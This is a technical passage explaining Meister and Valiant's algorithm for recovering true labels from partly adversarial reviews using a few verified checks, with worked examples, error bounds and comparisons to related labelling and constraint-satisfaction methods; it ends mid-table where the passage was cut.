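Finding the exact labels takes far more verified answers. If three of the 10,000 items are false, an analyst must verify about 2,060 random items for an even chance of finding at least one of them, and about 9,650 for a 90 percent chance of finding all three. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of items.

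### Certifying a guess and repairing it

A small random sample can show that a guess is bad without doing much to improve it. Suppose that 20 percent of 10,000 labels are wrong. Checking 90 at random will find about 18 errors, and correcting those leaves 19.8 percent of the labels wrong. Unless the items are related in some way, each verified answer can correct only its own label, so the number of checks needed to remove a fixed share of the errors is proportional to the number of labels.

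Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, simulated a system in which random checks did little to reduce errors. A cheap model sorted items into ten classes, and a second model, the verifier, accepted or rejected its answers. The verifier had a blind region covering 70 percent of the possible inputs, where it accepted every answer. Rejected items received their true labels, which the researchers used to retrain the cheap model. After eight rounds, 25 percent of the answers that reached users were wrong. Auditing a random 40 percent of the items and adding the blind-region cases to the training data lowered this only to 22 percent.

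Rajput and colleagues' explanation is that most audits fell on items outside the blind region, but this is hard to reconcile with a region that covers 70 percent of inputs. A more likely reason is that most of the audited answers were already right, and that the audits served as training data for the cheap model. Correcting 40 percent of the answers alone would have reduced the error to about 15 percent. Rajput and colleagues also caution that the size of the effect is specific to their artificial setup.

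In the same simulation, a much smaller audit would have been enough to test the verifier's own estimate of the error rate, which was 4.6 percent. If that estimate had been correct, 90 random checks would have found about four errors on average. At the true rate of 25 percent, they would have found about 22, enough to show that the estimate was far too low.

Repair requires less expert labeling when there is some indication of where the errors are. Candès and colleagues have an AI model label every item and report how uncertain it is about each label. They check a random sample against expert answers and use the results to choose an uncertainty threshold. They keep the AI's labels below the threshold and have experts label the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of the final labels are wrong.

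Candès and colleagues do not need a union bound over the possible thresholds, even though there may be as many thresholds as items. Raising the threshold keeps more of the AI's labels, so it never reduces the number of errors. The method therefore fails only if the sample is misleading at one threshold, the lowest at which the kept labels contain too many errors.

OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled three collections of texts for political bias, misinformation or stance on global warming, and 19 to 38 percent of its labels were wrong. In tests on these collections, the method kept the error below 5 percent, but experts still had to label 72 to 86 percent of the texts. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, experts labelled only about 40 percent.

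How many expert labels such a method saves depends on how well the model's uncertainty identifies its mistakes. On the political-bias texts, choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each text cut the share that experts had to label from 86 to 58 percent. Experts must still label a fixed share of the collection, so the number of expert labels grows in proportion to n.

Meister and Valiant avoid this problem because their constraints relate the items to one another. When a check contradicts their algorithm's guess, the verified label and the constraints can together determine the labels of a large share of the other items.

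## The recovery algorithm when each reviewer scores two items

Meister and Valiant's algorithm is simplest when every reviewer scores two items. If α is above the threshold for r = 2 and there are enough reviews, the reviews rule out at least one of the four patterns TT, TF, FT and FF for each pair of items, but never the true pattern.

The algorithm uses the forbidden patterns to guess every label. Either the guess is nearly right, or a few random checks will probably find a verified answer that determines more than half of the labels.

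### From forbidden patterns to implications

An *implication* is a rule of the form "if one item has this label, another item must have that one." Forbidding a pattern on two items x and y is equivalent to two implications, one in each direction. For example, if the reviews forbid TF, then y must be true whenever x is true, and x must be false whenever y is false.

| Forbidden pattern (x, y) | Implication from x | Implication from y |
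|---|---|---|
| TT | if x is true, y is false | if y is true, x is false |
| TF | if x is true, y is true | if y is false, x is false |
| FT | if x is false, y is false | if y is true, x is true |
| FF | if x is false, y is true | if y is false, x is true |

Every forbidden pattern involving x gives exactly one implication that starts from x, so among n items, x has n − 1 implications, one for each other item. Each implication starts from either "x is true" or "x is false", and at least half start from the same value. That value therefore determines the labels of at least half of the other items.

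Meister and Valiant call this the *optimistic* value of x, because an analyst who learns that x has it gets many labels from one verified answer. They call the opposite value *pessimistic*. If both values determine equally many labels, the analyst can call either one optimistic. The distinction depends only on the reviews, so the analyst can make it for every item before obtaining any verified answers.

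When the reviews forbid more than one pattern on a pair, the analyst can keep one and ignore the others, or use the extra information. For instance, if the reviews forbid both TF and FT, each value of x determines y.

### Guess, check and repeat

The algorithm guesses that every item has its pessimistic value, and then tests the guess on random items. In plain steps:

1. Start with all n items unlabelled.
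2. For each unlabelled item, find its optimistic and pessimistic values, counting only implications about other unlabelled items.
3. Obtain verified answers for 10 ln(1/δ)/ε² items drawn at random from all n. Set aside the answers for items that already have labels. If fewer than ln(1/δ)/ε answers are left, stop and report failure.
4. If all the answers that are left match the pessimistic values, give every unlabelled item its pessimistic value and stop.
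5. Otherwise, choose an item whose verified answer is its optimistic value. Label it, and label every item whose label follows from it.
6. If at least εn/2 items are still unlabelled, return to step 2. If not, label the remaining items arbitrarily and stop.

The bad reviewers can influence which pattern the rule forbids on each pair, and so which value of each item is pessimistic, but this does not help them much. If they arrange for most items to have their pessimistic values, the guess is good. If they arrange for most to have their optimistic values, a random check soon finds one of these items, and its label reveals many others.

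### An example with six items

Suppose items 1, 2 and 5 are true and items 3, 4 and 6 are false. The analyst doesn't know this, but has found one forbidden pattern for each of the 15 pairs. Each table entry gives the row item's label first. For example, TF in row 2, column 5 means that item 2 can't be true while item 5 is false.

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | FT | FF | FT | FF | TT |
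| **2** | | FF | FT | TF | TT |
| **3** | | | TT | FF | FT |
| **4** | | | | TF | TT |
| **5** | | | | | FT |

Collecting the implications for each item gives its optimistic and pessimistic values.

| Item | If it is true | If it is false | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 is F | 2 is F, 3 is T, 4 is F, 5 is T | F | T |
| 2 | 1 is T, 5 is T, 6 is F | 3 is T, 4 is F | T | F |
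| 3 | 4 is F | 1 is T, 2 is T, 5 is T, 6 is F | F | T |
| 4 | 1 is T, 2 is T, 3 is F, 5 is T, 6 is F | nothing follows | T | F |
| 5 | nothing follows | 1 is T, 2 is F, 3 is T, 4 is F, 6 is F | F | T |
| 6 | 1 is F, 2 is F, 3 is T, 4 is F, 5 is T | nothing follows | T | F |

The last column is the first guess, TFTFTF, which is wrong about items 2 and 3. Suppose the analyst verifies items 5 and 2. Item 5 is true, as guessed, but item 2 is also true, which is its optimistic value. It follows that items 1 and 5 are true and item 6 is false, so one failed check has correctly settled four of the six labels.

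Only items 3 and 4 are left, and the reviews rule out TT for that pair. If either item is true, the other must be false, but a false item leaves the other undetermined. Both items therefore have the pessimistic value "false", and the second guess is FF, which is correct. The pessimistic value of item 3 was "true" in the first round, when more items were unlabelled, so the analyst must recompute these values each round.

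### Why the algorithm works

If the constraints are valid, a failed check never produces a wrong label. Suppose a verified answer shows that x is true, and the reviews forbid the pattern in which x is true and y is false. The true labels never form a forbidden pattern, so y must also be true. The same argument covers the other kinds of implication.

A failed check also lets the algorithm label more than half of the unlabelled items. If n′ items are unlabelled, the optimistic value of one of them determines at least (n′ − 1)/2 of the others, which makes at least (n′ + 1)/2 items including that one. The number of unlabelled items falls by more than half each time, so the algorithm needs at most ⌈log₂(2/ε)⌉ rounds.

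The analyst can therefore make errors in only two ways, by accepting a partly wrong guess or by arbitrarily labeling a few leftover items. These cannot both happen in the same run, because accepting a guess labels every remaining item. Fewer than εn/2 items are ever left over, so they cannot cause too many errors.

A guess that passes is probably wrong about at most a fraction ε of the n′ items it covers, which is no more than εn items. To see this, suppose that it is wrong about more than that. Since n′ is at least εn/2, more than ε²n/2 items have wrong guesses, and each random draw finds one of them with probability above ε²/2. All 10 ln(1/δ)/ε² draws miss them with probability below

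(1 − ε²/2)^(10 ln(1/δ)/ε²) ≤ e^(−5 ln(1/δ)) = δ⁵.

For δ = 0.01, this is one in ten billion. The algorithm can make this mistake in any round, but there are so few rounds that the total probability stays far below δ. The probability of stopping at step 3 for lack of usable answers is also negligible, because on average there are at least five times as many usable answers as necessary.

The proof depends on the constraints. If too few people reviewed a pair, or if good reviewers share a mistake about an item, the rule may forbid the true pattern. A failed check can then lead to wrong labels, which the algorithm does not revisit.

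### A thousand items

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm may mislabel up to 100 items, and it stops looking for implications once fewer than 50 remain unlabelled. The table shows the slowest possible progress.

| Round | Unlabelled items | Errors if the guess passes, at most | Unlabelled items if a check fails, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 499 |
| 2 | 499 | 49 | 249 |
| 3 | 249 | 24 | 124 |
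| 4 | 124 | 12 | 61 |
| 5 | 61 | 6 | 30 |

If a check fails in all five rounds, the algorithm has labelled at least 970 items correctly and labels the rest, at most 30, arbitrarily. The maximum of 100 errors can occur only if the first guess passes.

When the items are arranged in a line, as in the earlier example where the labels are true up to some point and false after it, the algorithm does a binary search for that point. Suppose the first 900 of 1,000 items are true. The algorithm first guesses that the switch comes after item 500, which mislabels 400 items. If a check finds that item 700 is true, then items 1 to 699 are true as well. The second guess is the middle of the remaining 300 items, after item 850. If a check finds that item 880 is true, 120 items are left, and the third guess is after item 940. If a check then finds that item 920 is false, items 921 to 1,000 are false too.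 The algorithm labels the remaining 39 items, 881 to 919, arbitrarily.

### What the simple version costs

The simple version needs many verified answers. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, step 3 requires about 4,600 random draws in each round, so an analyst with 1,000 items would do better to verify them all. The number of draws does not grow with n, but five rounds can take 23,000, so the method saves effort only for much larger collections.

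The number of verified answers needed is proportional to 1/ε² because they concern random items from the whole collection. Testing a guess to within a fraction ε takes about ln(1/δ)/ε answers about unlabelled items. Near the end, as few as a fraction ε/2 of the items are unlabelled, so most draws are wasted on items that already have labels. Getting enough usable answers then takes about 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² draws, and Meister and Valiant take five times as many to be safe.

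Much of this effort is unnecessary. In the fifth round of the table, the algorithm allows at most six errors, although 100 would be acceptable. Meister and Valiant's full algorithm raises the permitted error rate as the number of unlabelled items falls, which makes the effort roughly proportional to 1/ε.

For r = 2, an even simpler remedy is to combine the settled labels with the pessimistic values of the other items, then test this complete labelling on random items from the whole collection. The analyst can also safely stop once at most εn items are unlabelled, because the settled labels contain no errors. With ε = 0.1, the procedure takes at most four rounds. If each round is allowed a quarter of the total failure probability of 1 percent, it needs 57 checks, or at most 228 in all, regardless of the number of items. These checks also test the settled labels, so they may reveal that some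 of the constraints are invalid.

The running time grows with the square of n, because finding the optimistic value of one item means looking at its pairs with all the other items. Doing this for every item takes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for a thousand items and about 500 billion for a million. Later rounds add at most a third to this, since each has fewer than half as many items as the one before and therefore less than a quarter as many pairs. Almost all of the time is spent working out the guesses, since reading off the labels that follow from a failed check takes at most n − 1 steps. A faster version estimates the optimistic values from a sample of pairs.

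The analyst could also follow chains of implications. If x being true implies that y is true, and y being true implies that z is false, then x and z need no constraint of their own. Meister and Valiant report that with chains, constraining about n^(3/2) randomly chosen pairs is enough when r = 2. For a million items, that is on the order of a billion pairs instead of 500 billion.

### A classical alternative

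Finding labels that satisfy constraints on pairs of items is the 2-satisfiability problem. Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan (1979), in *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Testing the Truth of Certain Quantified Boolean Formulas*, solve it in time proportional to the number of items plus the number of constraints. They draw each constraint as two arrows, each showing that one label implies another, and group the labels that imply each other through chains of arrows.

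The method finds a labelling that satisfies the constraints, but this labelling may be far from the true one. In the example with six items, seven labellings satisfy all 15 constraints, and one of them, FFTFTT, is wrong about four items.

Ben-David (2015), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, describes how such labellings are related. If one of the seven, FFTFTF, is the reference, the others can be described by a tree with item 1 at the top, items 2 and 5 below it, item 3 below item 2, and item 4 below item 3. Item 6 is separate from the tree. Each labelling either matches the reference, differs from it only on item 6, or differs on the items along a single path down from item 1. The true labelling, for instance, differs on items 1, 2 and 3.

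The tree shows why one answer can settle many labels. If item 2 differs from the reference, item 1 must differ too and items 5 and 6 cannot, so only the two items below item 2 remain undetermined. If item 2 does not differ, neither do the items below it. Ben-David proves that labellings always have this structure when no pair of items shows all four patterns. One well-chosen item can therefore represent a whole sample of verified answers. For example, if the analyst has verified items 2, 3 and 5, the answer for item 3 implies the other two.

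The structure also means that at most n + 1 labellings can satisfy the constraints. An analyst can therefore add the verified answers as further constraints and use the method of Aspvall and colleagues to find a labelling that satisfies them all. By the union bound, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this takes 110 verified answers for a thousand items and 175 for a million. Guessing and checking may need 228, which is fewer only above roughly 270 million items.

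So when each reviewer scores two items and the analyst can read every pair, the older method is the better choice. But it works only for pairs. Aspvall and colleagues note that the same problem with three items per constraint is NP-complete, which means no efficient method is known for it in general.

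## Extending the algorithm to three or more items per reviewer

The NP-completeness result concerns arbitrary collections of constraints. In the review problem, every set of r items has a forbidden pattern, which makes the task much easier. Meister and Valiant use these patterns to derive constraints on sets of r − 1 items, then r − 2, and so on down to single items, where the constraints amount to a guess at every label. The derivation relies on assumptions that may be false. If a random check contradicts the guess, the algorithm goes back up through the same levels until it finds reliable labels.

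### The reduction lemma

The descent depends on the lemma that if a set of r items has at least one forbidden pattern, then for any r − 1 of the items, some labelling of them forces the label of the remaining item.

To prove it, take a forbidden pattern and give the r − 1 items the labels they have in it. Because the full pattern is forbidden, the last item must have the opposite of its label in the pattern. For example, if the reviews rule out TFT on items x, y and z, then z must be false whenever x is true and y is false. Likewise, y must be true when x and z are both true, and x must be false when y is false and z is true.

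The reviews may also forbid TFF, in which case x cannot be true while y is false, whatever the label of z. Meister and Valiant still count that combination as forcing z, which is harmless because it never occurs in the true labels. An analyst can also avoid the case by keeping only one forbidden pattern per set.

Now fix a set of r − 1 items. Each of the n − r + 1 other items completes a set of r items that has a forbidden pattern, so at least one labelling of the fixed set forces that item's label. The fixed set has only 2ʳ⁻¹ labellings. At least one of them must therefore force the labels of at least

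(n − r + 1)/2ʳ⁻¹

other items. This is the set's *optimistic labelling*. With r = 3, every pair of items has a labelling that forces at least a quarter of the other labels. With r = 2, the set is a single item, and its optimistic labelling is the optimistic value from the two-item algorithm.

### The descending pass

The analyst does not know which sets have their optimistic labellings. The algorithm assumes that none do:

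1. For every set of r − 1 items, find the optimistic labelling and forbid it.
2. Every set of r − 1 items now has a forbidden pattern, so the lemma applies again. Find the optimistic labelling of every set of r − 2 items and forbid that too.
3. Continue down to single items. Forbidding an item's optimistic value leaves only its pessimistic value, and these values form the guess.

The original constraints come from the reviews, and the true labels satisfy all of them. The derived constraints assume that certain pairs of items lack their optimistic labelling. The reviews give no evidence for this, and it may well be wrong for some pairs. The assumptions also build on one another, because the optimistic labelling of a small set depends on which labellings the algorithm has already forbidden for larger sets.

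The algorithm makes these assumptions because it can gain information when they are false. If a set does have its optimistic labelling, learning this reveals the labels of many other items.

### The ascending pass

The analyst first checks the guess on random items. If every answer matches, the algorithm accepts the guess and stops. Otherwise, some item x has its optimistic value, which forces the labels of at least half of the other items. When reviewers score only two items each, those labels are certainly correct. When reviewers score three or more, the labels follow from derived constraints on pairs, so the analyst has to check them separately.

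The analyst draws new random items and compares their verified answers with the labels that x forces. If all the answers match, the algorithm accepts the forced labels and starts a new round on the remaining items. If item y contradicts its forced label, then x and y have the pattern that the algorithm forbade because it was the pair's optimistic labelling. The assumption that they didn't have this pattern was false, and their true labels force the labels of at least a quarter of the other items.

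If r = 3, these new labels follow directly from the reviews. If r is larger, they come from constraints derived for sets of three items, and the analyst checks them in the same way. Another failure adds a third item, and the three items then have their optimistic labelling.

The same argument works at every level. Suppose the analyst has verified the labels of i items, and these labels form the set's optimistic labelling. Together with the forbidden patterns on sets of i + 1 items, they force the labels of other items. If an item's true label differs from its forced label, it completes one of those patterns, which gives a set of i + 1 items with its optimistic labelling.

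This process must end because each failure adds one item to the set. When the set contains r − 1 items, the labels it forces depend only on the original constraints. Those constraints are valid, so the labels are correct. A round therefore has at most r − 1 failed batches of checks.

Meister and Valiant's procedure also runs a batch of checks at this last level. The batch can fail only if one of the original constraints is wrong, in which case the algorithm reports failure.

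### An example with five products

Suppose the company in the student survey sells a bag, a clock, a desk, a lamp and a mug. Students like the bag, the lamp and the mug, but not the clock or the desk. Each customer rated three products, and the reviews rule out one pattern of labels for each of the ten sets of three. Each pattern lists the labels in the order the products appear.

| Products | Forbidden | Products | Forbidden |
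|---|---|---|---|
| bag, clock, desk | FTF | bag, lamp, mug | FTT |
| bag, clock, lamp | TFF | clock, desk, lamp | FTF |
| bag, clock, mug | FTF | clock, desk, mug | TFF |
| bag, desk, lamp | FFT | clock, lamp, mug | TTT |
| bag, desk, mug | FFF | desk, lamp, mug | FTF |

The descent begins with the pairs. For the desk and the lamp, the relevant patterns are those that also include the bag, the clock or the mug. If the desk is false and the lamp is true, the first and last of these patterns force the bag and the mug to be true. No other labelling of the pair forces more than one product, so FT is the optimistic labelling. The other pairs work the same way.

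| Pair | Optimistic labelling | Labels it forces |
|---|---|---|
| bag, clock | FT | desk T, mug T |
| bag, desk | FF | clock F, lamp F, mug T |
| bag, lamp | FT | desk T, mug F |
| bag, mug | FF | clock F, desk T |
| clock, desk | TF | bag T, mug T |
| clock, lamp | FF | bag F, desk F |
| clock, mug | TF | bag T, desk T |
| desk, lamp | FT | bag T, mug T |
| desk, mug | FF | bag T, clock F, lamp F |
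| lamp, mug | TT | bag T, clock F |

The algorithm forbids all ten optimistic labellings. Eight of these derived constraints are true. The other two are false, because the desk and lamp really are FT, and the lamp and mug really are TT. The analyst cannot tell which constraints are false, and uses all ten to find the optimistic value of each product.

| Product | Optimistic value | Labels it forces | Guess | True label |
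|---|---|---|---|---|
| bag | F | clock F, desk T, lamp F, mug T | T | T |
| clock | T | bag T, desk T, mug T | F | F |
| desk | F | bag T, clock F, lamp F, mug T | T | F |
| lamp | T | bag T, desk T, mug F | F | T |
| mug | F | bag T, clock F, desk T | T | T |

The guess is wrong about the desk and the lamp. If the analyst checks the lamp and learns that students like it, the derived constraints force the bag and the desk to be true and the mug to be false. Only the bag's label is correct.

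The analyst then checks the desk and learns that students do not like it. This contradicts the forced label, so the constraint that forbade FT for the desk and the lamp was false. The algorithm returns to the original constraints. With the desk false and the lamp true, the reviews force both the bag and the mug to be true. Both labels are correct, although the lamp's label alone had seemed to force the mug to be false.

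Two verified answers have settled four of the five labels. The clock's label is still unknown, because the pattern for the clock, desk and lamp does not apply when the desk is false. The analyst could still work out that the clock is false, since the reviews rule out TTT for the clock, lamp and mug, and the lamp and mug are true. Meister and Valiant's algorithm doesn't follow such chains of implications, so it would leave the clock for another round.

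If the second check had been on the bag, it would have matched the forced label and missed the errors about the desk and the mug. In a large collection, the algorithm uses enough checks that it is unlikely to miss such errors.

### How much each round settles

A climb that ends with i verified items labels those items and at least a fraction 1/2ⁱ of the others. Since i is at most r − 1, each round labels at least a fraction 1/2ʳ⁻¹ of the unlabelled items. If the first guess passes, the round labels all of them. The table shows the resulting limits when ε = 0.1 and the algorithm stops once fewer than 5 percent of the items are unlabelled. The table counts only batches of checks that can fail when the constraints are valid.

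| Items per reviewer, r | Smallest share labelled per round | Rounds, at most | Batches of checks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 11 | 22 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 23 | 69 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 47 | 188 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1,533 | 13,797 |

Meister and Valiant's paper gives slightly different shares in different places. The explanation of the lemma gives 1/2ʳ⁻¹, which is the exact result of the counting argument for a set of r − 1 items. The pseudocode for the descent gives 1/2ʳ for the same set, which is weaker but also true. In the pseudocode for the ascent, 1/2ʳ is exact again, because r there is the size of the set after the failed check has added an item.

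The weaker figure, 1/2ʳ, is useful because it can be treated as a share of all the unlabelled items, without subtracting the r − 1 items in the set, as *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances III* (Chae, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows in its analysis of a similar descent. This works when the number of unlabelled items, n′, exceeds 2r, because (n′ − r + 1)/2ʳ⁻¹ is then at least n′/2ʳ. Meister and Valiant's faster version estimates optimistic labellings from a sample and guarantees only 1/2ʳ⁺¹ per round, which raises the limit on the number of rounds roughly fourfold compared with 1/2ʳ⁻¹.

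Higher levels also take more verified answers, because only answers about the forced items are useful there. Late in the process, when 5 percent of the items are unlabelled and one item forces half of those, about one random draw in 40 is useful. For a pair that forces a quarter, it is one in 80. The algorithm therefore doubles the number of draws at each level. The number of rounds and the number of draws at the top level both grow as 2ʳ, so the total grows as 4ʳ:

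k = Õ(4ʳ log(1/δ)/ε),

where Õ hides constants and smaller factors.

Meister and Valiant's published version states the same bound in terms of α, using the smallest r that satisfies the condition. If good reviewers never err, k grows roughly as (1/α)², so halving the share of good reviewers quadruples the number of verified answers. The exponent rises to 2.4 at p = 0.1 and to 7.6 at p = 0.4. The slower methods avoid this exponential growth in r, but Meister and Valiant leave open whether a nearly linear-time algorithm can also avoid it.

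### Where errors can enter

Errors can still come from a partly wrong guess and from the leftover items, but they can now also come from forced labels that rest on false assumptions. The run continues after acceptance at a middle level, so many rounds can each add errors.

These errors add up, but one error does not cause others. Each round starts a new descent from the original constraints on the unlabelled items alone, and the true labels of those items satisfy these constraints regardless of earlier mistakes. If an analyst used accepted labels to deduce further ones, as with the clock, one mistake could cause others unless the accepted labels were certain.

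Suppose the analyst runs enough checks that, with high probability, at most a fraction ε/2 of the labels in any accepted batch are wrong. The algorithm labels each item only once, so accepted batches contribute at most εn/2 errors. The leftover items contribute fewer than εn/2 more, so the total is at most εn. Meister and Valiant's full algorithm divides the errors less evenly between rounds to use fewer verified answers, but its total is also at most εn.

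As with successive guesses, every batch needs new random draws, and the chances of wrongly accepting a batch must add up to at most δ. For r = 3 and ε = 0.1, there can be up to 22 batches. With δ = 0.01, each batch needs about 150 useful answers, compared with 90 for a single test at the same 5 percent tolerance.

### The same reduction without verified answers

Anand, Lee and Sharma (2024) apparently arrived at the same reduction independently in *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances*. They wanted to decide whether any labelling satisfies all the given constraints when every set of r items has a constraint. They had no verified answers, so their algorithm tries the possibilities in turn.

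For r = 3, the algorithm tries every labelling of a pair that forces the labels of at least a sixteenth of the unlabelled items, and repeats the search on the rest. It also tries assuming that no pair's true labelling forces that many. Under this assumption, the labelling that forces the most items cannot be the true one, so the derived constraints must hold and the problem reduces to pairs. For any labelling that satisfies the constraints, one of these branches must be right.

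The search takes n^O(log n) steps. For a thousand items, the bound on the number of branches has more than 700 digits. Meister and Valiant avoid this search by using a few random checks to decide which assumptions to abandon.

Anand, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances II*, later replaced the search with a simpler method that builds the list of remaining labellings one item at a time. For a thousand items and r = 3, this can take about 10¹⁴ steps, whereas the first descent takes about half a billion. But the list contains at most 500,501 labellings, so by the union bound 178 verified answers are enough to choose from it with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Descending and ascending could require more than 3,000 verified answers, more than the number of items. The main advantage of Meister and Valiant's method is therefore its speed on much larger collections.

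All these methods assume that the true labels satisfy every original constraint. Chae and colleagues instead allow the true labels to violate up to B constraints. Their algorithm returns a list that includes a labelling with O(B^(1/r) log n) errors.

The descent works because limiting the violations at one level limits them at the next. At each level, if some set's true labelling forces a constant share of the items with at most about B^(1/r) mistakes, the algorithm can use that labelling. Otherwise, the true labels violate at most about rB^(1 − 1/r) of the derived constraints on sets of r − 1 items. For r = 3 and B = 1,000,000 violations, that is at most about 30,000 of the constraints on pairs.

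A tiny share of invalid constraints can hide a much larger share of errors. Suppose that r = 3, that the constraints forbid FFF for every set of three items among 10,000, and that 183 items are false. The true labels then violate about a million of the 167 billion constraints, or 0.0006 percent. Every other choice of 183 false items violates the same number, so the constraints do not determine which 1.8 percent of the items are false.

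## Reading only a small part of the reviews

The descent described above finds a forbidden pattern for every set of items, starting with sets of r items. With a million items and r = 3, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ such sets. Meister and Valiant's full algorithm instead computes a constraint only when it needs one, and estimates it from a random sample of sets. The work per item then doesn't depend on n, so the total running time is proportional to n.

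### What "local" means

An algorithm is *local* if it can work out one part of a large answer by looking at a small part of the input. *Fast Local Computation Algorithms* (Rubinfeld, Tamir and colleagues, 2011) defines this formally. A user asks for individual pieces of the output, such as the label of one product. The algorithm must answer each request in time that grows more slowly than the input, and all its answers must fit a single valid output. The second condition matters here because many outputs are valid, namely all labellings with at most εn errors. *Beyond Worst Case Local Computation Algorithms* (2024) uses a stricter definition in which the algorithm also erases its memory after each answer, so it can stay consistent only by reusing the same random choices.

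Meister and Valiant's algorithm labels all n items rather than labeling each one on request, but the number of review sets it uses for each label doesn't depend on n. In principle, a company could store the verified answers and the random choices, then label a product only when someone asks about it.

Many local algorithms work on sparse graphs, where each point has few neighbours, and examine only nearby points. Here every item shares a constraint with every other item, so no item has a small neighbourhood. Rubinfeld and colleagues mention a precedent for such dense problems, in which a small random sample of points determines a colouring of the whole graph that breaks relatively few rules. Meister and Valiant also rely on random samples.

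### Estimating an optimistic labelling

Suppose first that everyone scores two items. Finding an item's optimistic value exactly requires looking at its pairs with all n − 1 other items. An analyst can instead look at 28 of these pairs at random and choose the value that forces more of the sampled items. With probability above 99 percent, this value forces at least a quarter of all the other items. The optimistic value guarantees half, but a quarter is still a constant share. In their sketch of this case, Meister and Valiant aim for 49 percent, which would take more than 10,000 pairs per item because the sample would have to be large enough to distinguish 49 percent from 50.

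For larger r, the algorithm uses a recursive subroutine. Let t be a set of items and γ the allowed probability that the subroutine fails.

1. If t has r items, read the reviews of t and return a pattern that they forbid.
2. Otherwise, draw s = 3 · 2^|t| · ln(1/γ) other unlabelled items at random.
3. For each sampled item, run the subroutine on t with that item added, with γ/(2s) as the allowed failure probability. This gives a forbidden pattern for each of the larger sets.
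4. By the reduction lemma, each of those patterns means that some labelling of t forces the sampled item. Find the labelling of t that forces the most sampled items, and forbid it.

By the same counting argument as before, the winner forces at least a fraction 1/2^|t| of the sample. Meister and Valiant show in a lemma that, except with probability γ, it also forces at least half that share, 1/2^(|t|+1), of all the unlabelled items outside t. If its true share were lower, its share of the sample would have to be more than twice the true one, which becomes exponentially less likely as s grows.

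The constant 3 seems slightly too small. With it, the standard tail bound that Meister and Valiant use gives a failure probability of about √γ. A constant of 6 gives γ for any one labelling, and a slightly larger one covers all the labellings that the subroutine compares. This increases the number of reviews read but doesn't make it depend on n. The counts below use the published constant.

Suppose each customer in the student survey rated three products, and take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. To guess whether students like the lamp, the algorithm samples 58 other products, such as the mug. It needs a forbidden pattern for each pair of the lamp and a sampled product, but the reviews cover only sets of three. For the lamp and the mug, it therefore samples 172 third products, looks up the reviews of each set of three, and forbids the labelling of the pair that forces the most of the 172. Each of the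 58 pairs then gives an implication that starts from either "the lamp is true" or "the lamp is false". The algorithm guesses the opposite of whichever value forces more products. It looks up 58 × 172 = 9,976 sets of three to make this guess, however many products the company sells.

### Labelling the items

The algorithm also avoids unnecessary constraints. At the start of a round, it draws verified answers and computes guesses only for those items. If all of these guesses are correct, it computes guesses for the remaining unlabelled items and stops.

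If the guess for some item is wrong, the algorithm climbs as before, but at each level it computes constraints only for sets that combine the items it has climbed with and one newly verified item. Once the checks pass, it runs the subroutine once for each remaining unlabelled item, on the accepted set with that item added. If the resulting constraint forces the item's label, the algorithm records that label. Otherwise, it leaves the item for the next round.

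An unlucky sample can produce a poor guess for a product. But the verified products go through the same procedure as the rest, so the checks also detect errors from sampling.

### Running time

Each call of the subroutine makes s further calls, and the nesting is at most r − 1 levels deep. The number of sets it reads is therefore the product of the sample sizes at all the levels. These contain the factors 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2ʳ⁻¹, which multiply to 2^(r(r−1)/2). Meister and Valiant bound the cost of one call by

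(2 log(1/γ))^O(r²),

which does not involve n but grows very quickly with r. The table shows the cost of guessing every label once for a million items, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| Items per reviewer, r | Sets read per item | Sets read for a million items | All sets of r items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 9,976 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 4 | 6.1 million | 6.1 × 10¹² | 4.2 × 10²² |
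| 5 | 10 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 8.3 × 10²⁷ |

With r = 5, the algorithm reads about one in 800 billion of the existing sets, but a computer that looked up a billion sets per second would still need about four months. Linear running time makes the method practical here only when r is small or the analyst uses much smaller samples than the proof requires.

The growth stays linear over several rounds. Each round labels at least a fraction 1/2ʳ⁺¹ of the unlabelled items, so the numbers of unlabelled items at the start of each round add up to at most 2ʳ⁺¹n.

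The estimate also assumes that the analyst can look up all the reviews of a given set in constant time. Building an index that allows this requires reading every review once, and there may be far more than n reviews.

### Allowing more errors as fewer items remain

The simple algorithm for two items needs a number of verified answers proportional to 1/ε² because it enforces the same error rate in every round, even when most random draws fall on items that already have labels.

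Meister and Valiant therefore let the permitted error rate rise as the number of unlabelled items, n′, falls. In each round it is

(ε / (2 ln(2/ε))) × (n/n′).

The total number of errors still stays within εn:

1. Suppose a round labels ℓ of the n′ unlabelled items. Multiplying ℓ by the permitted error rate gives at most (ℓ/n′) × εn/(2 ln(2/ε)) errors.
2. The fraction ℓ/n′ is at most the integral of 1/t from n′ − ℓ to n′, because 1/t is at least 1/n′ over that whole range.
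3. Each round starts where the last one ended, so these integrals join up into one. If the rounds reduce the number of unlabelled items from n to εn/2, the combined integral is ln n − ln(εn/2) = ln(2/ε).
4. The rounds therefore contribute at most ln(2/ε) × εn/(2 ln(2/ε)) = εn/2 errors.
5. The items left over at the end, which the algorithm labels arbitrarily, contribute at most another εn/2.

The last round may leave well under εn/2 items unlabelled. This makes the integral larger but adds fewer leftover items to the total, which remains at most εn for any ε below 0.7.

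The number of random draws is now the same in every round. Testing for a given error rate takes a number of useful answers proportional to one over that rate, and a fraction n′/n of the draws are useful. The required number of draws is therefore proportional to

2 ln(2/ε)/ε,

in which n′ has cancelled out. For r = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Meister and Valiant's formula gives about 8,250 draws for the first batch of every round.

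| Share of items still unlabelled | Permitted error rate | Useful answers among 8,250 draws, on average |
|---|---|---|
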